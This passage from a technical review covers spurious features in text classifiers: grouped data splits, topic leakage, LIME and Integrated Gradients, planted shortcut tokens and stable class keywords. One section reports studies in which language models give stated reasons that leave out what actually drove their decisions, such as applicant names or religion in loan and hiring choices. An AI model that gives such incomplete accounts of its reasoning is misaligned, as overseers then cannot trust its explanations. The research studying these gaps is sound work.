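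Developers who want a test set with both new sources and a new period have to discard some texts. Suppose they reserve 20% of the sources and the latest 20% of the texts for testing, and every source publishes at a steady rate. Then 64% of the texts have both a training source and a training date, and 4% have both a test source and a test date. The other 32% fit neither set.

Grouping also changes the class proportions, because authors and sources rarely produce equal amounts of text in each class. In Verma's fake-news data, this change explained most of the apparent drop in performance on new subjects. Developers can correct for it by discarding texts from the larger class or by keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training set.

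### Unreliable news from unseen sites

Checking news articles one by one is slow, so many datasets give every article the label of its website. A classifier can then predict the label correctly by recognising the site. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested for this on NELA, a large collection of articles taken directly from news sites. They compared a random split with one that put all articles from a site in either the training set or the test set, keeping the two labels equally common.

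They also shuffled the labels among the sites, much like tossing coins for the novels, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything. They then trained new classifiers on a random split.

| Classifier and input | Random split | Unseen sites (standard deviation) | Random split, shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% (4.1) | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% (4.3) | 74.4% |
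| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% (11.9) | 95.0% |

With whole articles, RoBERTa lost only about two points when the labels became meaningless, so recognising sites would have been enough for almost its entire score on the random split. The classifier trained on the real labels may also have learned something else, since its 80.4% on unseen sites is well above guessing.

Some of that 80.4% may come from sites that resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues compared the unseen sites with the highest accuracy to those with the lowest. The high-accuracy sites were closer to training sites with the same label, relative to their distance from training sites with the opposite label. However, the distances were measured in RoBERTa's representations after training, where a site that the classifier misjudges will tend to lie near sites with the opposite label, whatever the reason for the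 mistake.

Accuracy on unseen sites depended heavily on which sites were held out. Over five runs with whole articles, it ranged from below 60% to above 90%, so a single run could have suggested almost no loss or almost complete failure. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of about 5.3 points for the average, so the 16.6-point drop is about three standard errors.

Time made less difference. Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers trained on articles from 2018 on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline in performance as the gap grew. They had thought a classifier might memorise events, because over 60 sources published more than 100 articles about one trade agreement within two days. They still recommend splitting by both site and time, because more powerful models might memorise events and a longer gap might matter more.

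Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) report similar results from a larger benchmark in *Yesterday's News*. They held out articles by time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. Their baseline model had particular difficulty with new classes of publishers, while differences between years within the same publishers were smaller than expected. Several earlier studies they review found lower accuracy in later periods, so the effect of time seems to depend on the collection. They also explain that sources are a common shortcut in this field because fact-checkers concentrate on false stories. Researchers therefore often fill the reliable class with articles from a few mainstream publishers, and a classifier then only has to recognise those publishers.

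### Political leaning of articles from unseen outlets

The drop for unreliable news could partly reflect harder test articles, because the two splits had different test sets. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by keeping the test set the same. Its 34,737 articles come from 73 news outlets, and the website AllSides labelled each article as left, centre or right. Only 3.1% of the articles have a different label from their outlet, so a classifier that recognises the outlet can still get nearly all the labels right.

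The test set contained 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. The researchers allowed the other 5,470 articles from these outlets into the training and validation data for the random split but excluded them for the outlet split, which removed about 16% of the collection.

| Classifier | Other articles from the test outlets available | Test outlets unseen |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a neural network that processes words in order) | 66.2% | 32.3% |
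| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

On unseen outlets, BERT was less accurate than always guessing the most common label, and only slightly more accurate than guessing among the three labels at random. The outlet split also left 14% fewer training articles, but that is very unlikely to explain a 43-point drop. Baly and colleagues trained each classifier only once and held out only 12 outlets, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

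The names of authors and outlets had already been removed from the articles, but BERT still predicted the correct one of the 73 outlets for 80.1% of articles. Always choosing the most common outlet would have been right for 10.2%, so other traces of the outlets remained in the text.

A classifier that used only the profile descriptions of each outlet's Twitter followers, and no article text, did much better on the unseen outlets, reaching 62.7%. Adding BERT's representation of the article raised this only to 63.1%. The original 79.8% was therefore very poor evidence that BERT could recognise a political position in the wording of an article.

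### Abusive tweets about football

By one estimate, abusive posts make up only 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so researchers search for them instead of sampling at random. The search can associate the abusive class with particular subjects and people. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had gathered by searching for words likely to bring up racist and sexist remarks.

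Only 44% of the abusive tweets in one collection contained an openly abusive word, the second-lowest share among six collections. Abusive tweets without such words should be difficult to classify, yet a fast word-based classifier had a suspiciously high macro F1 score of 80.5% on this collection in tenfold cross-validation, compared with about 70% to 72% on the two other collections gathered around chosen topics.

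Many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues applied the classifier to 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but at most about 5% of the 500 were abusive, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

The researchers then removed 25 topic words from the original collection, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, and the F1 score fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 query words instead lowered it to 76.3%. These losses are smaller than one might expect from the false alarms because other words tied to the same subjects remained, and the test tweets still came from the same collection.

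The classifier's score fell further, to between 53.0% and 61.7%, when the researchers tested it on the five other collections. Classifiers trained on the three collections closest to random samples scored higher on one another's data, from 70.1% to 85.8%. The collections also differ in platform and definition of abuse, so such comparisons do not isolate the effect of topic words.

The concentration of tweets in a few accounts is an even greater obstacle to a fair test. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Splitting by author puts all 1,915 tweets from the racist account in either the training set or the test set, leaving only about 15 racist tweets for the other. No split by author can therefore provide a usable test of whether a classifier recognises racism.

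According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two leading classifiers had overfitted to authors whose tweets were in both the training and test sets. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) describes an experiment by Arango, Pérez and Poblete, who improved performance on another collection by reducing bias in the training data and adding tweets from a different source.

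Wiegand and colleagues attributed differences between the six collections mainly to how researchers had sampled them, but this broader conclusion is less secure because the collections also came from different websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two factors by drawing both random and topic-based samples from the same collections.

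| Collection | F1 for abusive posts, random samples | F1 for abusive posts, topic-based samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 65.6% | 52.0% |
| Civil Comments, a commenting platform | 33.7% | 28.9% |

Topic-based samples gave lower scores on both collections, but changing the collection made a larger difference, so Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts matters more than the sampling method. This weakens comparisons between differently sampled collections, but not the experiment with football tweets, which directly tested what one classifier had learned.

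### When unseen topics resemble training topics

A grouped split works only if the groups really differ. In authorship verification, a program has to decide whether the same person wrote two texts, ideally from their style. Researchers often test on topics that do not occur in the training data, so that the program can't rely on topic words. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, showed that these supposedly new topics can unintentionally share information with the training topics, which they call topic leakage.

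The texts were fan fiction, stories that readers write about existing fictional worlds. The collection covers about 4,000 worlds, and each counts as a topic. In ordinary random selections, stories about "X-Men: Evolution" could be in the training set while stories about "X-Men: The Movie" were in the test set. "Star Wars" and "Star Wars: The Clone Wars" were another such pair.

Sawatphol and colleagues' remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of dissimilar topics before anyone divides them into training and test sets.

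1. A language model converts every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The average of a topic's vectors represents the topic.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between topics, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It starts with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
3. For every remaining topic, it computes a leakage score, the average similarity to the topics already selected multiplied by the highest of these similarities.
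4. It adds the topic with the lowest leakage score and repeats the calculation until it has the desired number of topics. It discards the rest.

Multiplying the average similarity by the highest similarity prevents the program from choosing a topic that nearly duplicates one selected topic but differs from the others. Suppose the program has already selected three topics. One candidate has a similarity of 0.80 to each, while another has similarities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70. The second has the lower average, 0.78, but its leakage score is 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.74. The first scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the program selects it.

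With 70 topics, HITS reduced the average similarity between training and test topics from 0.841 to 0.775. The researchers compared five verification methods on the HITS selection and on five random selections of 70 topics. One method, a "topic-fit" model, was designed to depend on topic. It hides the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and compares the two texts by the remaining words. Each score is the average of four measures, including F1 and AUC.

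| Method | Random topics | HITS topics |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR (language model) | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Topic-fit model | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 (neural network) | 0.671 | 0.648 |

All five scores fell, but only the drops for text compression and the topic-fit model were statistically significant. Topic leakage therefore inflated scores only slightly in this collection. The topic-fit model's score of 0.852 is surprisingly high for a method that should fail on new topics. The model compares the two texts in a pair, so it can use any content they share, even when training and test topics are kept apart.

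Content words may also carry real information about an author. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, describe separating style from content as an open question. They cite an earlier study in which many supposedly topic-neutral style features correlated with topic.

The effect on rankings was clearer. Sawatphol and colleagues divided each selection of topics into ten parts, tested on each in turn and compared the resulting rankings of the five methods. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.92 for HITS and 0.86 for the random selections, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Text compression had the best average rank in some random selections, and character sequences did in others. Someone using a single random selection could therefore have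 chosen either method, although their average scores differed by only 0.001.

The improvement in stability depends on how the program represents topics. Replacing the language model with either of two older kinds of topic model lowered the correlation to 0.65 and 0.78, below that for random selections. The correlation also fell to 0.84 when 100 topics were selected instead of 70. Users of HITS have to find settings that work for their own collection, and the collection needs enough labelled topics that they can discard most of them.

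### Topic-only baselines

Developers can also estimate how well a classifier could score from topic alone by building a baseline that receives information about the topic and as little else as possible. If this topic-only baseline scores as well as the full classifier, the test cannot show that the full classifier has learned anything beyond topic. If it scores much lower, the full classifier must also be using other information, though this may include names or traces of the source.

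Training a bag-of-words model is a quick, rough way to check for spurious features. Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression on only the titles in FakeNewsNet, a collection that relies on fact-checking websites. It was about 78% accurate, while BERT reached only 81% with the title and the whole article. The words with the largest weights for unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", because most of the unreliable articles had sensational titles about celebrities. Single words can be real evidence, so the small gap alone would not prove a fault, but celebrity names are a poor reason to distrust an article.

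Baselines are especially useful for large language models, because outside researchers cannot remove an author or topic from a company's training data. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without web access or a list of candidates. A model could identify the author of a research paper by recognising the writing or by knowing who works on the subject.

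To separate these possibilities, the researchers took 34 language-processing papers that were published after Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff and that a detector had labelled as human-written. They gave the model either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one early-career and one senior. They told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper. An answer counted as correct if it included any co-author.

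| Input | Papers with a co-author named | Share of 34 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | 4 | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 18 | 53% |
| Full main text | 26 | 76% |

Five keywords were rarely enough to identify an author, but the title and abstract led to over two thirds as many correct answers as the full text. The topic-only prompts had an advantage because they allowed two names, while the full-text prompt asked for one. With only 34 papers, the standard errors are about 9 points for the title-and-abstract accuracy and about 7 points for the full-text accuracy.

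A title and abstract already contain some of the authors' own wording, and a full paper adds technical detail and citations, so the 23-point gap between them does not measure writing style. Across the study's 120 papers, including some with AI-written text, Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 61% of the papers that cited their authors' earlier work and 30% of those that did not.

A rewriting experiment also indicates that content matters more than style for papers. When another model, Gemini 4 Argon, rewrote the texts to disguise their style while preserving their content, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers and from about 41% to about 15% on private peer reviews.

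## Explaining single predictions with word scores

A grouped split can show that a classifier relies on something that does not carry over to new authors or sources, but it does not identify the words responsible. For a linear classifier, developers can find them by looking at the weights. For a neural network, they need an explanation method that gives each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed to one prediction. LIME computes these scores by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, while Integrated Gradients uses the network's internal calculations.

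### How LIME scores words

LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any type of classifier. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes what the standard software does with a text that contains *d* different words.

1. It draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, picks *s* of the different words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default, it makes 5,000 altered texts this way.
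2. It runs the classifier on each altered text and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each altered text the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / (2ν²)), so that texts closer to the original count for more. The width ν is 0.25 by default.
4. It fits a linear model that estimates the classifier's output from the words still present. The coefficients of this model are the attribution scores.

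Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over the altered texts *z*, π(*z*) is the weight, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability and *g*(*z*) is the simple model's estimate. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text, they make it infinite for any model with more than *K* words, which limits the explanation to *K* words.

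One example is the graphics post that contains "pixel" once and "keith" five times, which the logistic regression with λ = 1 wrongly assigned to atheism with a probability of 0.66. Suppose the post also contains "thanks", a word with no weight.

| Words left | Share of altered texts | Weight | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|---|---|
| keith, pixel | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| keith, thanks | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
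| pixel, thanks | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| keith | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| pixel | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| thanks | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| none | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.47, adds 0.44 for "keith", and subtracts 0.26 for "pixel" and 0.01 for "thanks". The name therefore affected the score more than "pixel", the only word about graphics. For the complete post, the linear model gives 0.64, close to the classifier's 0.66.

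The fit can be misleading when a classifier combines words in ways a linear model cannot represent. Suppose a text contains three different words: "keith", "livesey" and one that the classifier ignores. The classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if either name is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting one name alone does not change the probability. LIME also deletes both names together, so it gives each a score of 0.33, but it gives the ignored word a score of 0.14. In a longer text, this error would spread over many words.

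Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words per text. The explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. These classifiers were simple enough for the researchers to know which words determined each prediction, unlike a large neural network.

### How Integrated Gradients scores words

A neural network first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient for one of these numbers is the rate at which the output changes when that number increases slightly. A large gradient suggests that the token is important, but an important token can also have a small gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient is zero at an input of 2, although the input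 is responsible for the entire output.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by following a straight path from a blank reference input to the actual one. For text, the reference often consists of embeddings in which every number is zero. The score of input number *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα,

where *x* is the actual input, *x*′ is the reference, *F* is the output and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

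In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Five steps give a score of 0.8 in this example, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact result. Exact scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the reference, so developers can check the sum and add steps if it is too far off.

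A token's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding. Networks often split surnames and other rare words into several tokens, so a program has to combine the token scores into one score for the word. If a name's three tokens score 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the name scores 0.4 if the program adds them and 0.3 if it takes the maximum.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. The method gave high scores to sensible phrases such as "how many" for questions about numbers. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" triggered the yes-or-no class.

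Integrated Gradients was derived from formal requirements, such as a score of zero for any input that cannot affect the output. Other methods also meet these requirements. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, while an established alternative divides it equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of requirements lead to Integrated Gradients, but only if the path is fixed in advance.

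### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people without machine-learning expertise. They used the two classifiers that distinguish atheism posts from Christianity posts. These scored 57.3% and 69.0% on separately collected web pages, but the one with 57.3% had scored higher than the other on newsgroup posts.

In the first experiment, people recruited online compared the two classifiers' explanations for six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The researchers ran four conditions with 100 people each. They produced the explanations with either LIME or a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, and picked the posts either at random or so that the explanations together covered as many important words as possible.

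Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. LIME led to more correct choices than the simpler method, and the broader selection of posts helped greatly.

In the second experiment, ten people looked at ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the worse classifier should not use. The researchers then trained ten new classifiers, each without the words that one person had marked. Five more people examined each new classifier, which led to 50 classifiers, and another round led to 250. The participants did not know that the web pages existed.

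Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3% as participants removed more words. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. With the broader selection of posts, participants removed about 200 words over three rounds, and 174 of those words were each chosen by at least half of the participants. With random posts, participants removed about 157 words and accuracy improved less.

These results come from a favourable case, because many of the spurious features were header words such as "Posting", which are obviously unrelated to religion.

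### Differences between runs and settings

LIME can give different scores for the same prediction because it deletes words at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. One of their classifiers separated electronics from cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one cryptography post, LIME selected the same three words every time: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about atheism and Christianity, it selected six words per run, and the selection changed between runs.

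Using more altered texts reduces this random variation, which roughly halves each time the number of texts quadruples. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores approach fixed values, but the number of altered texts needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the ninth power of the number of different words. This is a worst-case bound, and many fewer may be enough in practice. Averaging scores over many documents and runs also helps when describing a whole class.

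Neither remedy removes the effect of the settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews the many variants of LIME that researchers have proposed to deal with such problems.

### Names that look like evidence

Zhang and colleagues considered all three words in the cryptography post informative and wrote that the words made the classifier seem very credible. But "sternlight" appears to be a poster's surname and "netcom" an internet provider. If so, two of the three words were document-specific, and the explanation gave the researchers unjustified confidence in the classifier even though it stayed the same in 100 runs.

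A reader can also wrongly dismiss a highlighted name as spurious when it may be legitimate evidence, as "nasa" is for the space group. An attribution score estimates how much a word affected the output. To judge whether the word will still predict the class in new texts, a reader has to know where the texts came from.

Word counts alone also don't show whether a classifier uses a word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out that "never" often appears in contradictory pairs in a collection of sentence pairs, but that a classifier trained on the collection may not use the word.

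### Shortcuts planted in text

Different methods can also give the same word different scores. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*) applied four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for a sentence from a film review. One method gave "Eastwood" the highest score, LIME and another method gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. Nobody knew how BERT had used the name, so nobody could tell which method was right.

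To create cases with a known answer, the researchers planted shortcuts, which are simple rules that predict the label without performing the intended task. They used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens into the copies and labelled each copy according to its tokens, enlarging each collection by 20%. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only when a second token was also present. In the last, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

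They trained BERT and an LSTM on the enlarged collections. Both models classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while models trained without the shortcuts got 50%. The shortcuts must therefore have determined the predictions. Average accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcuts.

The researchers then checked whether the planted tokens ranked at the top of each explanation. The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. This is measured on the top token for single-token shortcuts and on the top two for the others. Each range covers all three collections. The gradient method scores each token by the overall size of its gradient at the actual text.

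| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder reference | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |

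No method was best for both models. Gradient size worked very well for BERT but often found only one of two planted tokens for the LSTM. Integrated Gradients did poorly on BERT with the zero reference and usually better with a placeholder token. The choice of reference, which few users would examine, can therefore determine whether they see the shortcut. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but was less reliable for pairs. All results come from one training run per model. The planted rules also had no exceptions, unlike most associations between names and classes.

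Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic shortcut. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, changing about 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%. GPT-2 trained on these reviews classified 84.1% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54.3% after they inserted the name associated with negative reviews. For negative test reviews, inserting the name associated with positive reviews reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%.

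The researchers then compared how strongly each method scored the planted name and a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients at every shortcut frequency they tested. The results were similar whether they used the sum or the maximum of the token scores. This comparison is easier than a real search, because the researchers already knew which name to check.

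In question answering, the top scores can miss the relevant words even when the answer is in the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines cases in which a model copied the correct answer from a passage but none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched it. The highest scores went to common words, descriptions near the answer or words from the question. These were selected failures, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

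### Features the user does not suspect

A reader who doesn't know what to look for may overlook a spurious feature even when the explanation highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only on images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class and confirmed that the resulting models relied on the added feature.

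When the tag was visible, Integrated Gradients usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the explanations had an average similarity of 0.67 to an ideal explanation that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But explanations for a sound model, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to the same ideal, so a user could have wrongly concluded that this model relied on the tag. None of the gradient-based methods reliably revealed the blur.

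The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious feature.

| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
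| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty classifier. That method requires the user to name the suspected feature before the program can test it.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, also with images, gave a more favourable result. They trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. However, snow is easy to see, and almost half of the students had already thought of it.

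*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes Adebayo and colleagues' general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. It compares explanations of faulty models with those of clean ones, but a developer checking a single classifier usually has no clean model to compare it with.

Words may be easier to judge than pixels, since a reader can easily see that a highlighted "Posting" is out of place. A surname that resembles a technical term, such as "sternlight", is harder to spot. Word scores also cannot directly represent features such as a text's length.

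### A language model's own reasons

Developers who use a large language model as a classifier can ask it why it chose a label. The model produces this explanation in a separate computation after its answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information behind the decision (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026). In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised approximate sums, but said it had added the digits and carried the one (*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026).

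In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in seven models from 2025, which wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting applications for jobs, loans or university places. They made pairs of applications that differed in one factor, such as a name. They flagged a factor if it significantly shifted decisions in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

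In four models, names associated with Black applicants raised the share of applicants invited to interview by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and the models rarely cited the names as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable in the other, although the figures were identical.

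The effects were small, and about a third of the flagged effects had confidence intervals that included zero. The models also cited many of the factors the researchers tested, which explains 83% of the cases in the published results where the researchers did not flag a factor for a model. A stated reason can therefore help identify a spurious feature, but the absence of a name from a model's stated reasons is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

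Further training for classification may make the problem worse. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) found that versions of GPT-3 trained to classify texts by simple rules were poor at stating those rules. It suggests, without testing the idea, that this may be because training in effect added a linear classifier that the model could not describe.

Asking a model which change to a text would reverse its answer has not solved the problem either. The change must be small to show which word mattered, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models could reverse the answer or make a small change, but had difficulty doing both.

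*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to name the most influential word in a text, using the output of an attribution method as training labels. A model trained this way can also learn the attribution method's errors.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's stated reasons help to predict how it will behave on related inputs. In one of the paper's examples, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, although changing them altered its answer.

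## Keywords for a whole class, checked by repeated training

An attribution score describes how one trained classifier used one word in one text. Among instructional texts, the most important word may be "preheat" in a recipe and "tips" in a guide to tax returns, so a single text doesn't show which words the classifier generally associates with instructions. The scores also depend partly on chance, since a classifier trained again on slightly different texts may rely on other words. To describe a whole class, researchers combine scores from many texts and, ideally, from many training runs.

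### How SACX selects keywords

In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) extended their earlier work into a seven-step method called Stable Attribution Class Explanation (SACX). They applied it to 38,760 texts from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), the eight-class collection of web texts they had used before.

1. Shuffle the texts and use 67% for training and 33% for validation, with the same class proportions in both.
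2. Add a new output layer with random starting values to the language model XLM-R, then train the whole model.
3. Classify the validation texts, accepting a class when its probability exceeds 0.7. Keep only correct classifications, and score every token with Integrated Gradients.
4. Divide each token's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in the text. Scores of 6, 3 and 2 become 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. A word split into several tokens gets the highest of their scores.
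5. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text as candidates.
6. Repeat the first five steps 100 times and average each word's scores for the class.
7. Discard words that occur in fewer than five documents and words that were not candidates in more than 70% of the runs. Rank the rest by average score.

A word's selection frequency for a class is the share of runs in which it is a candidate for that class. One text is enough for a word to count as a candidate in a run.

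### Words that disappear after retraining

Before Rönnqvist and colleagues applied the 70% cutoff, the ten highest-scoring words for Informational Description, a class that includes research papers and reports, were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". Their average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. But "colin" had been a candidate in only three runs, and each of the others in only one.

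The highest-ranked word to pass the cutoff was "abstract", which ranked 45th, with a score of 0.56 and a selection frequency of 98%. To collect 100 stable keywords for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, with a range of 1,775 to 67,859 across classes.

Rare words reach the top of the unfiltered list because an average of a few scores varies more than an average of many. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent scores has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Among tens of thousands of words with only one or two scores, some will have very high averages by chance.

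The cutoff affects which words are kept. In their 2021 paper, Rönnqvist and colleagues accepted words with selection frequencies as low as 62%, and their keywords for Narrative included "lollies" at 66%. "Kardashians", at 76%, would have passed the later cutoff too.

After filtering, most of the keywords fit their classes. The following examples all come from the top 15 of each list.

| Class | Keywords and selection frequencies |
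|---|---|
| How-to | how (97%), recipe (97%), tips (97%), preheat (87%) |
| Interactive Discussion | question (98%), answer (98%), forum (98%) |
| Informational Description | abstract (98%), introduction (98%), summary (98%) |
| Narrative | bundesliga (98%), reuters (98%), zlatan (98%), psg (97%) |
| Opinion | review (98%), bible (98%), thursday (98%), psalm (95%) |

Many words in the published top-15 lists share the highest selection frequency, 98%, so two of the 100 runs may have produced no usable candidates.

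### How many texts a stable word needs

A word can be a candidate only if the validation set includes a text that contains it. Each text has a 33% chance of being in that set, so if *m* texts of a class contain the word, the probability that at least one of them is included is about 1 − 0.67^*m*. The word's expected selection frequency is no higher than this, even if the classifier classifies every text correctly and always gives the word a high score.

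| Texts of the class that contain the word | Highest expected selection frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

The cutoff therefore works partly as a minimum document frequency. A name that occurs in only one text has almost no chance of passing, however often the text repeats it, but a name in ten texts can pass easily. A selection frequency of 98% does not mean that the word is common in the class. CORE has over 14,000 Narrative texts, so ten would be fewer than one in a thousand.

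The ten texts can also be posts by one author. SACX splits the texts at random, so the author's name will usually help to classify the validation texts.

If a grouped split kept all ten posts on the same side, the name could be a candidate in at most about a third of the runs, and in those runs the classifier would have had no training posts from which to learn it. Repeated training with grouped splits could therefore remove many author names that remain with random splits.

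### Distinctiveness and coverage

To compare keyword lists, Rönnqvist and colleagues defined measures that use the top 100 keywords of each class. Intrinsic distinctiveness is the average share of a class's keywords that no other class has:

Dist_int = (1/|*C*|) × Σ_*c* |*K*_*c* \ *K*_¬*c*| / |*K*_*c*|.

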